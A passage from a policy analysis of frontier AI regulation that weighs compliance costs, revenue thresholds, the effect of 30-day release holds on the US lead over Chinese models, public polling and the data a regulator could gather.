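A fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. The Future Society estimated that compliance took a share of investment 19 times as large for the smallest models as for the largest. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes this argument and cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. But its main example is a hiring tool that must meet different rules in California, Colorado and New York City, and none of those rules regulates frontier models.

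California and New York reserve the heavier duties in their frontier AI laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is aimed at small developers. The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, a campaign by a coalition of companies and universities, warned that New York's original bill would deter open-source work. The state later replaced a test based on computation with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

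Exemptions can discourage growth, however, because a company takes on new duties once it passes the threshold. The best evidence comes from France, where many labour rules apply to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just under the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms did when demand for their products rose, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules.

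The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules cut French innovation by about 5.4%. This is a meaningful loss from rules that had nothing to do with technology. But the figure depends on the model as well as the data, and it is based on patents, which miss much of what software companies do. The loss was almost entirely in minor improvements, with little effect on major breakthroughs. The economists also did not measure what workers gained from the rules.

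A frontier threshold would probably discourage growth less. France has thousands of firms with close to 50 employees, while few AI companies are close to $500 million in revenue. For a company just under that threshold, $1 million of paperwork would be 0.2% of revenue, which gives it little reason to stop growing. The FRONTIER Act's upper threshold could matter more. A developer that just passes $5 billion in total revenue over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, and the $32 million for a verifier in the table above would take nearly 2% of that.

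The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* warns that AI rules could repeat the effects of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, gives this warning some support. It found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. But the GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, whatever its size. Its effect on apps is therefore a strong argument for exempting small companies from frontier rules, but a weaker one against the rules themselves.

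Large developers can gain from regulation in ways that a revenue threshold doesn't prevent. They can help write the standards, or see them before smaller rivals do, as happened with the government's framework in 2026. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model also has to wait when a regulator holds back that model, even though the start-up has no duties itself.

### How far a hold would set the United States back

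Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of models' capabilities, and the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If nothing else changes, a 30-day hold costs

14 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2 points

The informal restriction on GPT-5.6, which lasted 12 days, would have kept about half a point from the public. These figures are averages, but scores rise in jumps, so holding back a model for a month when it raises the record by five points keeps all five from the public for that month.

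Raschka's estimated three-month lag for the best Chinese open-weight model equals about 3.5 points at this pace. A 30-day hold that applied only to American models would cut the American lead to about two months. But the developer could keep improving its model during the hold or let selected customers use it, so the hold would reduce the lead in publicly available models more than the lead in what the laboratories can do.

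Delays from repeated holds don't accumulate as long as the developer keeps working on the next model. If a regulator held every release for 30 days, the public would get each model 30 days late, but the delay wouldn't grow. If the developer had to stop training during each hold, however, four holds a year would set it back 120 days every year. At that rate, the three-month lead would be gone in about nine months.

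Holding a model back from the company's own researchers falls between the two. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the progress lost during a 30-day hold is

30 × (1 − 1/s) days

A model that made research 20% faster would cost the company 5 days, and one that doubled its speed would cost 15. The table assumes four models a year:

| Hold of 30 days on every model | Effect on capabilities |
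|---|---|
| Public release only | Public always 1.2 points behind, with no further loss |
| Internal research, new model makes it 20% faster | 0.8 points lost each year |
| Internal research, new model makes it twice as fast | 2.3 points lost each year |
| All training stops | 4.6 points lost each year |

The losses in the last three rows accumulate, since each model arrives later and so does everything built with it. This matters most for the draft SAFE AI Act, which includes a review before internal use. As AI becomes more useful for research, such a review delays more research, but officials also have more reason to examine a model that speeds up research that much. A regulator could reduce the loss by letting researchers use the model during the review, but only on computers with no access to the internet or live company systems.

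These calculations assume that Chinese developers keep the same pace, which may not be right. They can train on the outputs of released American models, so a hold would slow them too. Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, though the assessment focuses heavily on political content.

Theft could shrink the United States' lead in AI far more than any of these holds, because a rival that stole the weights of the best American model would erase the whole lead at once. Few companies have shown publicly that they protect their weights well, so a law that improved security might preserve the lead better than one that sped up releases.

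Europe had few frontier developers even before the AI Act, so the Act can't be the main reason for the gap, although critics often say Europe regulated itself out of the race. Still, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said would "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The European Commission itself has accepted that its rules are a burden. In November 2025 it proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws, and it expected the changes to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, according to its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). That figure covers many laws besides the AI Act.

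### Trust, one national rule and the wish to slow down

Supporters of regulation reply that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it. There is little direct evidence for this, and many people already use AI despite worrying about it. A better argument is that accidents also cause delays. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted about 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. OpenAI had to pause its own training after the attack on Hugging Face. A 30-day review could speed up development on balance if it had even a one-in-ten chance of preventing a year-long halt, since it would save about 36 days on average.

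A federal law could also save companies money by replacing many state laws. Ripon Advance reported that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws. The saving may be modest for frontier developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws share scope, definitions and core duties, and already form a coherent system in which Illinois adds the audits. If complying with each law separately cost $840,000 a year, three would cost about $2.5 million. If four-fifths of the work for one law also satisfied the others, the total would be about $1.2 million, and replacing all three with one similar federal law would save less than $400,000 a year.

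Small businesses that use AI would save even less, because the July text lets states regulate how businesses use AI. The hiring tool in Fortune's example would still be subject to three sets of rules. Congress could also displace those rules, but that would be a decision about hiring discrimination and would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Some people also see delay as a benefit. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would welcome the 1.2 points, but they want an international slowdown, and a hold on American models alone would achieve only part of that.

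In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous.

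These polls are good evidence that American politicians would not face a public demanding faster releases, but weaker evidence of support for any particular law. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object to waiting a month for a better product, or to losing ground to China. A more useful poll would describe a specific hold, its likely cost and the risk it might reduce.

### Facts that could settle the disagreements

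Better data would narrow most of these disagreements, and a regulator could collect much of it in its first two years:

| Question | Useful evidence | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cost much? | Hours and computing power spent on work that a developer would otherwise have skipped | A cost close to 10% of spending would justify cutting duties; one below 1% would not |
| Do holds prevent harm? | How often a review finds a problem the developer had missed | If reviews rarely find anything, most models should go straight to release |
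| Do thresholds protect large firms? | Whether companies cluster just below them, and whether new developers keep appearing | Clustering would favour duties that increase gradually |
| Do holds help China? | Whether the lag of Chinese models shrinks after American holds | If it stays the same, Chinese developers probably depend on American releases |
| Do holds slow research? | How much faster researchers work with the newest model | A large speed-up would make reviews before internal use expensive |

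An experiment could test the last question. While a model is under review, a developer could let a randomly chosen half of its research teams use it on isolated computers, and compare their progress with that of the other half. The developer would have a reason to exaggerate the difference, so the regulator would have to choose the teams and decide in advance how to measure their work.
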